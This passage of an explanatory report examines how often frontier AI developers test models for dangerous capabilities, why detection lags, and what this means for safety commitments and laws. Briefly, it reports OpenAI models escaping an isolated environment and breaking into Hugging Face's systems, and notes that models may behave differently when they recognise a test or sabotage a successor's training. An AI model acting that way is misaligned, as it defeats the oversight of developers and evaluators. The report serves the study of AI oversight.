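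Adaptation is less useful when defence is much slower or more expensive than attack, or when no good defence exists. In those cases a buffer of a few months mostly delays the harm, and the argument for restricting the capability becomes stronger.

AI developers expect the buffer to be short for cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell the tools they recommended, but they also know better than most what unreleased models can do.

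### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A few months later, a discovery by AI companies set off most of the steps described above. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error would not remove them, and users have to switch to different algorithms.

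Suitable replacements already exist. Cryptographers have long expected that powerful quantum computers will break much of today's encryption, and the US standards agency NIST has published post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses don't affect these standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

The companies told the US government first. They say they did so "promptly" and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. This may help keep attackers from repeating the work, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how long the response took.

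*NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's cryptography research had been on hold since October and Google's since November, at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA). The public warning came on 2 December. If Anthropic paused in response to the discovery, at least a month passed between the discovery and the warning.

That day the NSA and two other US cybersecurity bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. The NSA did not name the affected algorithms, so most organisations learned that they should hurry but not exactly which of their systems were at risk.

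Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with their most critical systems finishing earlier. If they meet this date, they will finish within seven months of the statement. Other organisations may take much longer. Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that many had been working towards 2030, and that in March Google had recommended 2029. An organisation that keeps to Google's date could finish more than a year and a half after the two companies.

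Even an immediate switch to new encryption would come too late for some information. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption protects data sent from now on, but not copies already taken. Protecting those copies would have required switching before they were stolen, when no one had yet found the weaknesses.

The disclosure also shows the value of testing before release. The companies could restrict access to the findings and tighten security around their most capable models while they were still unreleased. They began adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. If they had found the weaknesses after release, other users might have found them too, and telling the government first would have achieved less.

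### Preparation before the finding

Anthropic and OpenAI can plan to switch to quantum-resistant encryption within months because others spent years preparing. According to The Information's *NSA Advises Immediate Switch to Post-Quantum Cryptography After AI Findings*, the move has been under way since about 2016. NIST published its first finished standards in 2024. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, the companies would have had no finished standards to adopt, and the response could have taken eight years longer.

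Cryptographers made those preparations because they were worried about quantum computers, and the work happened to suit a problem that AI discovered first. Anthropic, by contrast, built its ASL-3 protections for the capability it expected. In both cases much of the work came before the finding, so the time from finding to safeguard is a poor estimate of how long the same response would take from scratch. For example, a company might switch on a classifier in a day after spending seven months building it.

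Developers cannot know which capability will come next, and preparing for everything would be expensive, so one option is to prepare in ways that help with many possible findings. For example, the NSA recommends "cryptographic agility", which means designing systems so that their owners can quickly switch algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

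The newer standards may also need replacing one day. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them. Sabin reports that independent cryptographers consider it no practical threat, because it would take far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. But if someone finds a better attack, an organisation that can swap algorithms easily can respond much sooner than one that has to rebuild its systems again.

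Agility has to be built in from the start, and some equipment lacks it. The NSA warned that certain devices keep the same cryptographic protection for their entire working life. If a weakness is found in such a device, the owner's response time is the time it takes to buy and install a new one.

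## The testing intervals that developers and laws have set

The people who set testing intervals have based them on concerns other than how long a developer would take to respond. A developer that knew its response time could use it to choose an interval. Anthropic, the first company to publish a safety policy for frontier models, doubled its interval in 2024 because its staff needed more time to test properly. Other rules set no interval and instead call for a test when a developer releases a model or notices that one has improved.

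### Tests, reports and audits

Rules with similar intervals may require tests, reports or audits. A test measures what a model can do, a report discloses what the developer knows, and an audit checks whether the developer has kept its promises. Only tests limit how long a new capability can go unnoticed. A company could issue quarterly reports based on year-old tests, and an auditor might still confirm that it had fully followed its policy.

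The table lists the main intervals and triggers in company policies and in two American state laws, California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315.

| Source of the rule | What it requires | Interval or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Test | Every three months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Comprehensive test | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements |
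| Anthropic, February 2026 | Public report on risks | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Outside review of compliance | About once a year |
| Google DeepMind | Test | First external deployment, then meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |
| OpenAI | Independent test by outsiders | When available and feasible |
| SB 53 | Report on catastrophic risk | Every quarter |
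| SB 315 | Independent audit of compliance | Every year |

### Anthropic's three-month interval

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in September 2023 and set a testing interval of three months. After a year, the company reviewed its compliance and found that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic said the extra time had let its staff improve elicitation (getting a model to perform as well as it can) and that this had led to better evaluations.

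Anthropic judged that overrunning its three-month interval by three days posed minimal risk. The company could identify the lapse only because its policy set a specific interval, rather than promising to test "regularly".

A test can be done on time and still be done badly. The same review found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step, or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that this had made its models look much weaker than they were, but GPT-4 Turbo's results with better tools showed that such choices can matter a great deal.

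### The move to six months

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the shorter schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and work on better methods. It does not explain how Anthropic originally chose three months.

Testing half as often but more thoroughly can lead to earlier detection of a capability that a rushed test would miss. But models also improve more during the longer interval between tests. This drawback is larger now than it was in 2024, because time horizons now double in about half the time they took on METR's earlier trend.

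Anthropic did not mention the time needed to respond in its explanation. At the time, the company was building its ASL-3 protections, which took effect about seven months after it published its plans. If it had waited for a worrying test result before starting work, a capability that appeared just after one test could have gone without those protections for about 13 months (six until the next test and seven for building). Testing every three months would have cut this to about ten months. In this example, starting early shortens the gap by up to seven months, compared with at most three for testing more often.

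### Fourfold growth or six months

The six-month limit was only one part of the new rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a rewrite in 2026, describes the procedure. Staff first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo comprehensive testing. It counted as such if either of these conditions held:

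- It performed notably better on automated tests in risky areas, which the policy defined as a fourfold or greater increase in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capabilities had accumulated.

The employee in charge of the policy could also order a comprehensive test. Otherwise, no further testing was necessary. Anthropic counted the six months in calendar time because it had no good measure of how much such improvements added.

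The two conditions compensated for each other's weaknesses. The compute trigger brought the next test forward if progress sped up. The six-month limit made a test due even if nobody had trained a new model, so testing could catch improvements that effective compute misses, such as better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly notes that safeguards may need updating when attackers find new methods, even if the model has not changed.

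Whether the fourfold increase in effective compute or the six-month limit comes first depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates doubled progress with a hypothetical year in which effective compute grows 81-fold instead of ninefold. At ninefold growth, effective compute would take about seven and a half months to quadruple, so the six-month limit would come first. At 81-fold growth, it would quadruple in less than four months. A developer that tested only every six months would then let effective compute grow ninefold between tests, well beyond the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy.

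Neither condition depended on how close a model already was to a threshold. The IAEA visits more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb, but Anthropic's triggers were the same for every model, and one just below a threshold could cross it long before its effective compute had quadrupled. To address this, the policy required that a model pass a comprehensive test only if it was unlikely to reach any threshold without surprising advances in ways of enhancing finished models. If Anthropic could not show that, the stricter protections applied, as they did to Claude Opus 4.

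The policy set no separate interval for the preliminary assessments. It called for them routinely and "as needed", so an outsider could not have told whether one was late.

The policy was even looser about cyberattacks. It set no capability threshold for them and let Anthropic test a model before or after deployment. The company hoped to publish updates about every six months.

### Risk Reports since February 2026

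Anthropic rewrote its policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) and dropped its commitment to pause. The new version introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the company is going ahead with them. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, write that no other frontier AI company explains such decisions in a structured way, and note that the new policy no longer mentions cyber operations.

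Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, which is similar to the old testing intervals. But Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains neither the fourfold trigger nor any other fixed interval for tests. Each report must include evaluation results for every model it covers, but the policy does not specify how recent the evaluations must be.

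Version 3.4 also lets a report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's reasons again concerned quality. It wanted its reports to be more thorough than the system cards it publishes with new models, and to remain applicable for several months, without having to add recent developments at short notice. The disadvantage is that if two reports come out six months apart, the information in the first could be seven months old by the time the second appears.

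Anthropic fills part of this gap by analysing individual models outside its regular reporting schedule, under rules refined in May 2026. It publishes an analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model in internal use, it has 30 days to publish one after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, either by automating research or by acting against its developers' intentions. Each Risk Report also reviews decisions to use such models internally, but only after the company has started using them.

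The 30 days start only when Anthropic concludes that a model poses greater risks. If staff begin using a model in March and Anthropic decides this in May, the analysis is not due until June. Outsiders may also judge the same models differently, as METR did when it reviewed the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

The policy has a separate timetable for external reviews. Anthropic sends the report to the reviewers within a week of submitting it to its board, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. It has to arrange a review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, requests one, or if a model has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

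About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but does not focus on whether the company's conclusions about risk are right. Williams and Freund object that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

### Waiting for a release or an incident

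Google DeepMind ties its tests to events, beginning with a model's first external deployment. Release is a sensible time to test because it is the developer's last chance to withhold a dangerous capability from the public, but it may be too late if staff have already been using the model for months. Williams and Freund welcome the fact that Anthropic's reports also cover internal models, since a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it.

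Google DeepMind's later tests depend on a noticeable improvement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects to this, and its objection also applies to Anthropic's off-cycle analyses, which depend on someone judging a model to be significantly more capable. But Anthropic's next Risk Report at least sets an outer limit of six months, which a rule based only on events lacks.

The study scored the published policies of twelve companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. On risk treatment, the part that covers continuous monitoring against thresholds, the median was 21%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54% on that part. The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and some may test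 more often than they promise.

The study also criticises phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes similar wording from OpenAI, which says it will work with outside evaluators "when available and feasible", and from Google DeepMind, which includes external evaluations "as appropriate". Neither phrase lets an outsider work out when the next evaluation is due.

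Incidents can also prompt a review. In July and August 2026, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated how OpenAI's models had escaped from an isolated computing environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Such a review sends scarce evaluators where something has clearly gone wrong, but in this case the harm had already happened.

*Embedded Assessments* also suggests earlier triggers, such as a major increase in capability, new permissions for a company's AI agents, or evidence that a safeguard has failed. Many of these would be visible only inside the company, so evaluators would depend on the developer to tell them promptly. The two might also disagree about whether a trigger had occurred.

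### Periodic duties in law

The regular intervals in SB 53 and SB 315 apply to reports and audits. SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund think these reports have broadly the same contents as Anthropic's Risk Reports and the Safety and Security Reports that the EU's Code of Practice requires. The EU code also requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations.

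Under SB 315, large developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with these requirements.

An audit like this can confirm that a developer follows its framework without showing that the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer promised to test its models every 18 months. Auditors could confirm that it kept its promise, even if open-weight models matched a new capability long before the developer tested for it. The quarterly and yearly intervals are also the same for every capability, whereas the IAEA's depend on how long a state would need to convert the material.

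California's law may also discourage developers from stating an exact interval. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. Finishing a round of tests three days late might count. A developer could avoid this risk by finishing on time or by promising to test "periodically" instead of every three months.

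### Arriving without notice

Unannounced reviews keep a developer from preparing for the evaluators. *Embedded Assessments* describes spot checks in which the developer knows that evaluators will come within a certain period but not on which day. It gives examples from other fields, including food and drug manufacturing and UK food hygiene enforcement. If evaluators might come at any time, companies also have a reason to maintain good practice between visits.

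Surprise visits are expensive to organise. The developer may need to vet the evaluators, give them secure devices, arrange supervision and perhaps pause a large training run. Surprise also adds little when the developer could not easily change what the evaluators will look at. Advance notice probably affects a review of how staff handle safety alerts more than a biology test on a finished model. Random dates can lengthen the worst-case delay, as in the inspection games.

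### Evaluators who stay

*Embedded Assessments* recommends continuous assessment, in which outside evaluators stay at a developer and have much the same access as its employees. Developers frequently start using new models internally, give them more tools and change how the models are monitored, and the paper concludes that AI is advancing fast enough to justify a permanent presence. Each American nuclear plant already has at least two resident inspectors, and bank supervisors maintain a continuous presence at US banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

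This argument is based on how fast AI is changing, without an estimate of how long a response takes. But standing access could also speed up the response. Evaluators would already know the systems and could investigate a problem without first negotiating a new agreement. They could also follow repairs to completion and check whether the repairs still worked after later changes.

The first embedded assessments were short. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. The investigation at OpenAI took six days instead of the planned two, because the evaluators needed further visits to clarify questions and address limitations in earlier versions of their report. METR's later study of acceleration at Anthropic took eleven weeks. Because there is so little experience with these reviews, their length is hard to set in advance,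 and a strict end date may discourage evaluators from pursuing an unexpected finding.

Permanent access also has drawbacks. Evaluation organisations have few staff to spare, and developers would have to host and supervise the evaluators all year. Evaluators who work beside a company's employees for a long time may also become less independent. Their organisation could rotate them, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems. Alternatively, colleagues based outside the company could review the evaluators' findings.

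Where continuous assessment is not yet feasible, the paper recommends periodic reviews of flexible length, with further reviews after important events. It gives three months as an example interval. According to the paper, the right interval depends on how quickly the developer's systems are likely to change and how much the reviews cost, but the paper does not include response time as a consideration.

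Under either arrangement, evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The developer would hear about problems before then, and evaluators could take serious or unresolved concerns to its board, so the developer could start repairs before publication. But people outside the company might have to wait for the report. A hospital that relied on the public reports to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks could learn of a finding three months after the evaluators made it, or later if the developer needed time to check the report for sensitive information.

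Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators ongoing access, with desks in its offices and company laptops. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised them employee-like access. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026, and he wants legislation to include them.

*Embedded Assessments* does make one suggestion that takes response time into account. Evaluators could ask a developer's technical staff whether its methods for keeping models from pursuing harmful aims will still work in three, six and twelve months. If staff expect a method to fail, the evaluators would ask whether a replacement will be ready in time. If a method were likely to fail in six months and its replacement would take nine, the developer would go three months without a working method, however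 often anyone tested its models.

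## Why a test held on schedule can still detect late

Testing every six months limits the delay in detection to six months only if each test would find any dangerous capability the model already has. Similarly, a neighbour who checks a freezer every day but looks only at its power light may not notice that the food is thawing.

Suppose a developer tests every six months, and each test has a 50% chance of finding a given capability. If the capability appears just after a test, finding it takes two more tests on average, or 12 months. There is a one in eight chance that the next three tests all miss it, leaving it undetected after 18 months. With tests every three months and the same 50% chance, the average delay would be six months, the same as with six-monthly tests that never miss. This supports Anthropic's decision to test less often but more thoroughly, provided that the extra time improves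 the tests.

The example treats each test as an independent chance of detection, but evaluators who reuse the same questions and tools will probably miss what they missed before.

### A model of detection rates

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, worked out mathematically how imperfect tests delay the discovery that AI has crossed a threshold. They chose their numbers for illustration and used no data about real systems. The model can therefore show what makes detection late, but not how late today's tests are. It makes four main assumptions:

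- Danger lies on a single scale, and evaluators can order their tests by the level of danger each one can reveal.
- Each part of the scale has a detection rate, which is higher where the tests are more sensitive.
- Tests can miss a danger but never raise a false alarm.
- Evaluators take the highest level that any test has revealed as their estimate of how dangerous AI is.

The lag is the time from when AI crosses the threshold until the evaluators' estimate exceeds it. If the detection rate is a constant *r* and AI has risen *d* levels past the threshold, the chance that no test has yet revealed the crossing is e^(−*rd*). At a rate of 0.5, this chance is 61% after one level and 8% after five. At a rate of 2, it is 14% after one level and practically zero after five.

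In the first example, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and danger rises by one level per time step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing after half a time step on average. Tests a quarter as sensitive take 1.5 time steps on average and have just under a 10% chance of never detecting it. If a time step were four months, the average delays would be two months for the sensitive tests and six months for the less sensitive ones.

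In the second example, the evaluators have few tests for anything above level 6, so the detection rate above that level falls to 0.1. The weaker set of tests has a 40% chance of missing the crossing altogether, yet its average lag falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because the average leaves out crossings that nobody detects. A developer that seems to find dangerous capabilities quickly may therefore be finding only those that are easy to detect.

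The model also assumes that an unchanged test will give the same result on later, more capable AI models. Under that assumption, rerunning old tests more often cannot reveal what they missed.

Bova and colleagues used the model to ask where evaluators should spend a limited budget. If evaluators test only for dangers close to what AI can already do, their estimate falls further and further behind. If they test only for the dangerous level, they cannot see AI approaching it, so they may have too little time to prepare, or may even cut back on testing because they have found so little. Bova and colleagues conclude that evaluators should divide their effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe capabilities.

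Past accuracy also doesn't guarantee future accuracy. In one simulation, competition leads developers to invest heavily in tests at first and then cut back. The estimates stay accurate until AI becomes too capable for the early tests, and then the errors suddenly grow.

Real dangers can't all be measured on one scale, and real tests raise false alarms. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to work out the detection rates implied by evaluations from METR and another evaluator, Apollo Research. The IAEA can plan for a 90% chance of detection, but AI evaluators have no reliable way to calculate their own chance of detection.

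### Days instead of weeks

Evaluators are more likely to miss a capability when they have little time to test. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often have to share a single connection to the model, with a usage limit that rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

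Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures on how much time outside evaluators had for testing before deployment. Chen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The table shows some of these figures, including those for tests by SecureBio, which evaluates models for biological risks.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for access or testing |
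|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Most of the figures are far below the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. They are not strictly comparable, since some cover the period of access to the model and others the period of evaluation work, and many models have no published figures. Nor do they show a steady decline, because METR had longer with GPT-5 than with the models before it.

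More computing power would remove only part of the delay, because people have to do some of the work. METR needs about 1,000 runs to measure a model's time horizon, and in theory these take only about a day. But its staff first have to learn how a new model behaves and choose suitable software for it. They then restart runs that break, and several people review suspected cases of cheating.

METR expected its test results for o1-preview to understate what the model could do. METR had too little time to improve the software through which the model used tools, and the model had too little computing time for the tasks.

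Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a long time. It received a first version 12 days before the launch and a second two days later, and has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Anthropic released the model on 5 February as a more capable successor to Opus 4.5.

Some tests take longer than even the EU's 20 days. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a forum post by a METR researcher, mentions a months-long study of how much AI helps people develop biological weapons.

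### Capabilities that appear after the test

A model can become more capable after a test without a new release, because users find better prompts, connect it to better tools or train it further. GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws are an early example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a later one, involving the scaffold, which is the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. In one automated test, the model did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold as with the company's standard one. Some employees thought a powerful enough scaffold would already bring the model close to Anthropic's threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher.

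Suppose a developer tests a model in January and finds nothing dangerous, but in May someone builds a scaffold that lets it carry out serious cyberattacks. A developer that tests only new models would not test this one again. One that retests every six months would do so in July, but would still miss the new capability if its evaluators used the January scaffold.

Attackers also have to learn how to draw out a model's full capabilities, so a capability that only experts can draw out is less dangerous at first. But once the model is public, many people can experiment with it for months, while the outside evaluators may have had a week.

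To reduce the risk of underestimating a model, Anthropic tests several versions from different stages of training, including some without safety training, and bases its assessment on the best score any of them achieved. This helps if one version happens to do badly, but it cannot account for tools that do not exist yet. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a thorough evaluation can give a misleading result.

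### Internal use before outside tests

Developers also use new models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that during pre-release testing, the models helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most severe risks, such as a model that sabotages the training of its successor. Apollo adds that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. For a model that acts against its developer or speeds up AI research, the time available to respond starts when staff begin using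 it.

Internal models can be much more capable than public ones. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimated that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about five points on METR's index between late February and late September 2026. The estimate is based on METR's chart of Anthropic's models, which dates each internal model from the day most employees could use it. Brinton would restrict companies to publicly released models for their own research.

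*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a less drastic proposal. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each new version with an auditor, then wait before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait would initially be 10 days and perhaps eventually 90. annawang would let the developer keep training the model during the wait, because blocking the next round of training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. The wait would guarantee time for a test, but evaluators would still need good tests.

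Outside evaluators are starting to get access earlier. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, covering training, evaluations and internal use. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Other tests will have to cover questions such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

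### Tests that models have outgrown

A low score on a hard test can show that a model is below a threshold. Once models score near the top, the test can no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it.

Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research, and Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job. Running the same benchmarks every week would not have settled whether the model had reached the threshold.

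Harder tests take time to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates what METR would need to add 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. Models may also become too capable for a test before it is finished. When the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* asked why METR did not simply add longer tasks, the reply was that models seemed to have partly mastered one new set during its development.

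Harder cybersecurity tests can also be expensive to build. The head of the evaluation company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require serious, unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would be bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea.

The METR researcher predicted in early 2026 that if progress continued at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities by mid-2027. Evaluators can still catch up for a while by building harder tasks, as Kinniment and colleagues did in November. But each new set has to be ready before models become too capable for the last one, and evaluators have less and less time to build it.

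Anthropic avoided part of the problem. Its next threshold for automated research required a report on sabotage risks. Anthropic promised to write that report for every model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5 without first establishing whether the model had crossed the threshold, so the report no longer has to wait for a test result that may never be clear.

### Signs that detection is running late

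Outsiders cannot see a capability that every test has missed, but they can compare the date a model was tested with the date it was announced. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day Anthropic announced the model. The observations were of an early version on 23 September, so they do not cover any capabilities the model gained in the following 47 days. Early testing is useful because it leaves more time to respond, but the final version then needs another test.

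If a company used to support its conclusions with test scores and now cites staff opinion, its models have probably outgrown the tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 judges that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, but notes "some uncertainty". An evaluator's refusal to give an assessment, like Apollo's, is a stronger sign that a model has outgrown the tests.

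Readers can check which version of a model the developer tested. If the developer publishes results only for the version with safeguards, a low score may mean that the safeguards worked and that the capability is still there for anyone who removes them. If an old model scores much higher with a new scaffold, earlier tests probably underestimated it, and perhaps other models of the same generation too.

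Missing results are harder to interpret. METR has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its time horizons page among recent models that did not yet have a time horizon. METR says that its capacity is limited and that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. Someone who relies on METR's chart may therefore notice a jump in capability months after it happened, though the gaps do not suggest that the missing models are dangerous.

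Redactions can hide a late detection. METR's report on acceleration at Anthropic included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

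## What follows for threshold commitments

A company that promises to have safeguards in place when a model crosses a capability threshold has to see the crossing coming early enough to build them. Suppose the safeguards take seven months, about as long as Anthropic's ASL-3 protections took, and a test shows that the company's models are three months from the threshold. For the remaining four months, the company must either stop advancing its models or break its promise by going ahead without the safeguards.

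Anthropic ran into this problem with the protections that were meant to follow ASL-3, which would have had to secure its models' weights against states. In early 2026 its leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy that February, thought the highest security level on RAND's scale was not currently possible. Keeping the promise could therefore have meant pausing for years.

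### Putting the alarm below the dangerous level

One remedy is a safety buffer, so that a model triggers a warning before it reaches the dangerous level. In an early version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations" that would flag a model if it might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

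A buffer that lasts only until the next test leaves no time to respond. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would last a little over nine months if effective compute grew tenfold in a year. With tests every three months, the company would have at least six months left after the warning. With tests every six months, it might have only three. Neither is quite enough time to build something like ASL-3 from scratch. A developer can gain time by testing more often or by making the buffer larger, but even constant testing would leave no more time than the buffer lasts, which in this case is about nine months.

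The alarm's intended meaning also matters. Google DeepMind researchers tentatively proposed a trigger for self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They said a model that set it off was likely to be within a sixfold increase in effective compute of the critical level. Such a model might be only a twofold increase away, but a developer that wants a sixfold buffer needs to know that the model is almost certainly more than a sixfold increase away.

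The main objection is that nobody can measure this distance well, as Anthropic admitted about its own buffer in 2024. A developer can compensate by setting the alarm threshold even lower, but then more models that are far from dangerous will trigger it.

### Preparing the safeguards first

If safeguards are ready before a test shows they are needed, the response takes only as long as switching them on. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal that the company reached early. The goal was to develop an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as good as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for finding them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027, but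 it finished on 6 October 2026.

This remedy takes money and staff time, some of which will go to dangers that never appear or take an unexpected form. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic makes no hard commitment to reach the Roadmap's goals, though it calls them "ambitious but achievable" and says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. The argument for such modest goals is that a team can plan for a target it knows how to reach, while an impossible one tends to distort its priorities.

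Models can also reach a threshold before the preparations are finished. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* lists the dates in Anthropic's first Roadmap. Anthropic thought AI might automate its research as soon as early 2027 and expected to reach most of its goals by then, but its date for a broad improvement in security was July 2027. It declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress in November 2026, eight months before that date.

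### Acting when nobody can rule the threshold out

Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Acting before the need is confirmed saves time but puts unnecessary safeguards on some harmless models, which is tolerable when the safeguards are classifiers.

Claude Opus 4.6 was a harder case. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company, though it judged that Opus 4.6 could not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic argued there was very little risk of its models automating any kind of research because Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job. If the survey of 16 employees behind that judgement was misleading,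 the conclusion about risk was too.

Anthropic still wrote its promised report on sabotage risks. Acting on doubt alone was easy because the action was only a report. When the required safeguards are more expensive, a developer has a strong reason to decide that it can still rule the threshold out.

Another objection is that developers can rule out less and less as models become too capable for the tests. Eventually the rule requires safeguards for every new model, regardless of test results. That may be acceptable for classifiers, but it would be very expensive for security against state attackers.

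Two weeks after the announcement about Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the threshold it had found hard to rule out. According to Williams and Freund, the new policy replaced both of its thresholds for AI research with a single one, the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic also stopped promising to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. thezvi wanted another threshold somewhere between what Opus 4.6 could do and a doubling of progress. Without one, the policy gives no formal warning until progress has doubled or Anthropic expects it to.

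### The promise to stop

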